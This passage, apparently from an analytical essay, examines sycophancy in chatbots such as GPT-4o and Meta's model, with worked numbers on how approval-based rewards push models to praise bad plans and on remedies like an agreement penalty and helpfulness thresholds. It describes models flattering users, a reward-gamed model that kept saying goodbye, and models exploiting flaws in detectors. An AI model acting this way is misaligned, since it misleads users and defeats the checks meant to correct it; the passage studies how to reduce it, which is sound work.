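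The comparison leaves out what happens after a rejection. Reporters whose stories keep getting rejected start to check their facts, and a company whose model fails a test retrains it until a version passes. The released version then behaves as it does partly because OpenAI rejected others that praised bad plans. Klenk can't easily dismiss this, since he explains aims in terms of function. If selecting for approval can give a model's praise the function of pleasing people, selecting for honesty should be able to give it the function of informing them.

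The reply holds only for flattery above the limit set by the launch test. For example, three candidate models might praise bad plans 10, 25 and 60 per cent of the time, with users preferring the more flattering ones and the test allowing a rate of up to 30 per cent. OpenAI's standard would rule out the model at 60 per cent, but the A/B test would then pick the one at 25 per cent over the one at 10 because users preferred it. Over many updates, this procedure would keep the model close to the limit.

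A launch test can also select for approval. Han and colleagues built a model to predict hearts, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with A/B test results across ten versions of Meta's chatbot. They suggest using it to block any version that would get fewer hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. A company following this rule might reject a version because it stopped flattering people.

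Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, but it is a better signal than a thumbs-up given right after a compliment, because people may have since learned how their plans turned out. If they never find out, as can easily happen with advice about a quarrel, they may stay grateful for bad advice for years.

The sycophancy score that OpenAI used to train GPT-5 is more likely to reduce indifference, because it affects how the model learns to answer. The size of the effect depends on what the score penalises. In the earlier example with equal weights on the primary and approval signals, the model praised 62 per cent of bad plans and 88 per cent of good ones. If engineers subtract 0.2 from the reward for every answer that praises a plan, those rates fall to 38 and 73 per cent. If they subtract it only for praise of bad plans, the rate for bad plans still falls to 38 per cent, but the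 rate for good plans stays at 88 per cent.

Both penalties reduce flattery equally, but users can learn more about the plan from praise given under the narrower one. The narrower penalty also requires a scorer that can judge the plan. OpenAI hasn't published its criteria, so outsiders can't tell which kind of penalty GPT-5's training more closely resembled. *FIGS* found that models were cold when told to prioritise accuracy, which suggests that overcorrection is a real risk, although that coldness came from a prompt and not from training.

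### Two ways to change the reward

Shapira and colleagues have worked out how large a penalty on agreement needs to be. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses a user's false belief and 0 otherwise. Engineers would then train the model on a corrected reward:

r′ = r − λA

The smallest λ that keeps training from making the model more sycophantic on a given prompt is

λ = max(0, log(m₁ ÷ m₀) ÷ β)

where m₁ and m₀ are, as before, the averages of exp(βr) for agreeable and corrective answers. If the reward already favours correction, λ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, the penalty cancels exactly the advantage that agreement would have had. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models no more sycophantic than the starting one, this is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution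 differs from another.

For the bad plan with equal weights, the penalty λ is 0.1, the same amount by which the validating answer had outscored the candid one. With the penalty, the two answers score the same, and the model validates the plan 50 per cent of the time, as it did before training, instead of 62 per cent.

This also shows that the remedy is modest. The primary signal alone would have brought the rate down to 18 per cent, while the penalty only stops it from rising. If GPT-4o already flattered people before OpenAI trained it on user approval, as the March version suggests, the penalty would have left that flattery in place. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in their open models was present before preference training began, so the problem could be common.

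Engineers also need a way to detect when a response agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues suggest using another language model, training a small classifier, or examining the model's internal activity. They warn that users often only imply what they believe, that a neutral answer can be hard to tell from mild endorsement, and that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would also take too much computation, so they propose a single value that holds sycophancy steady on average. The model could still become more sycophantic on some prompts.

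Han and colleagues at Meta, whose reward for hearts had produced a model that kept saying goodbye, suggest a different remedy in an appendix to their paper. They would train for hearts only when an answer scores highly for helpfulness. They expect that a helpfulness score would allow a farewell at the end of a conversation but not in every reply.

The simplest version of this is a minimum score. Suppose the primary signal measures helpfulness, answers have to score at least 0.6 on it, and training then rewards only approval. The table compares this minimum with the penalty, assuming the penalty applies to all undeserved praise. It also adds the mediocre plan from earlier, where candour scores 0.8 on the primary signal and praise, which is also undeserved here, scores 0.7.

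| How often the model praises the plan | Bad plan | Mediocre plan | Good plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no remedy | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| Agreement penalty | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| Approval only, helpfulness at least 0.6 | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Approval only, helpfulness within 0.05 of the best answer | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The minimum score eliminates praise for the bad plan, which the penalty can't do. But it makes the model *more* likely to overpraise the mediocre plan, because both answers pass and only approval then decides between them. A model trained this way would have been much less embarrassing in April 2025 because it would have rejected the absurd ideas that people posted online, but it might still have misled people whose plans were merely weak.

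The last row shows a stricter rule than Han and colleagues propose. It lets approval decide only between answers that are almost equally helpful. Accuracy would then determine what the model says about a plan, and approval would affect little more than how it says it. The tactful friend does something similar when she praises the dialogue before criticising the plot. Of these options, this rule would do most to answer the charge of indifference.

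It would also depend heavily on the helpfulness score. Meta's score came from a reward model trained on annotators' choices between answers, and Shapira and colleagues found that reward models can score agreement higher than correction. If praise for a bad plan scores more than 0.05 above the candid answer, the strict rule excludes the candid answer. The agreement penalty could still catch such a case because it uses a separate detector, so engineers might do best to combine the penalty with the rule.

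Neither team has shown that its remedy fully works. Han and colleagues left theirs to future work, and Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. Shapira's team does cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made the selected answers less sycophantic. OpenAI's sycophancy score for GPT-5 may work similarly, but the company hasn't said how it combined that score with its other rewards.
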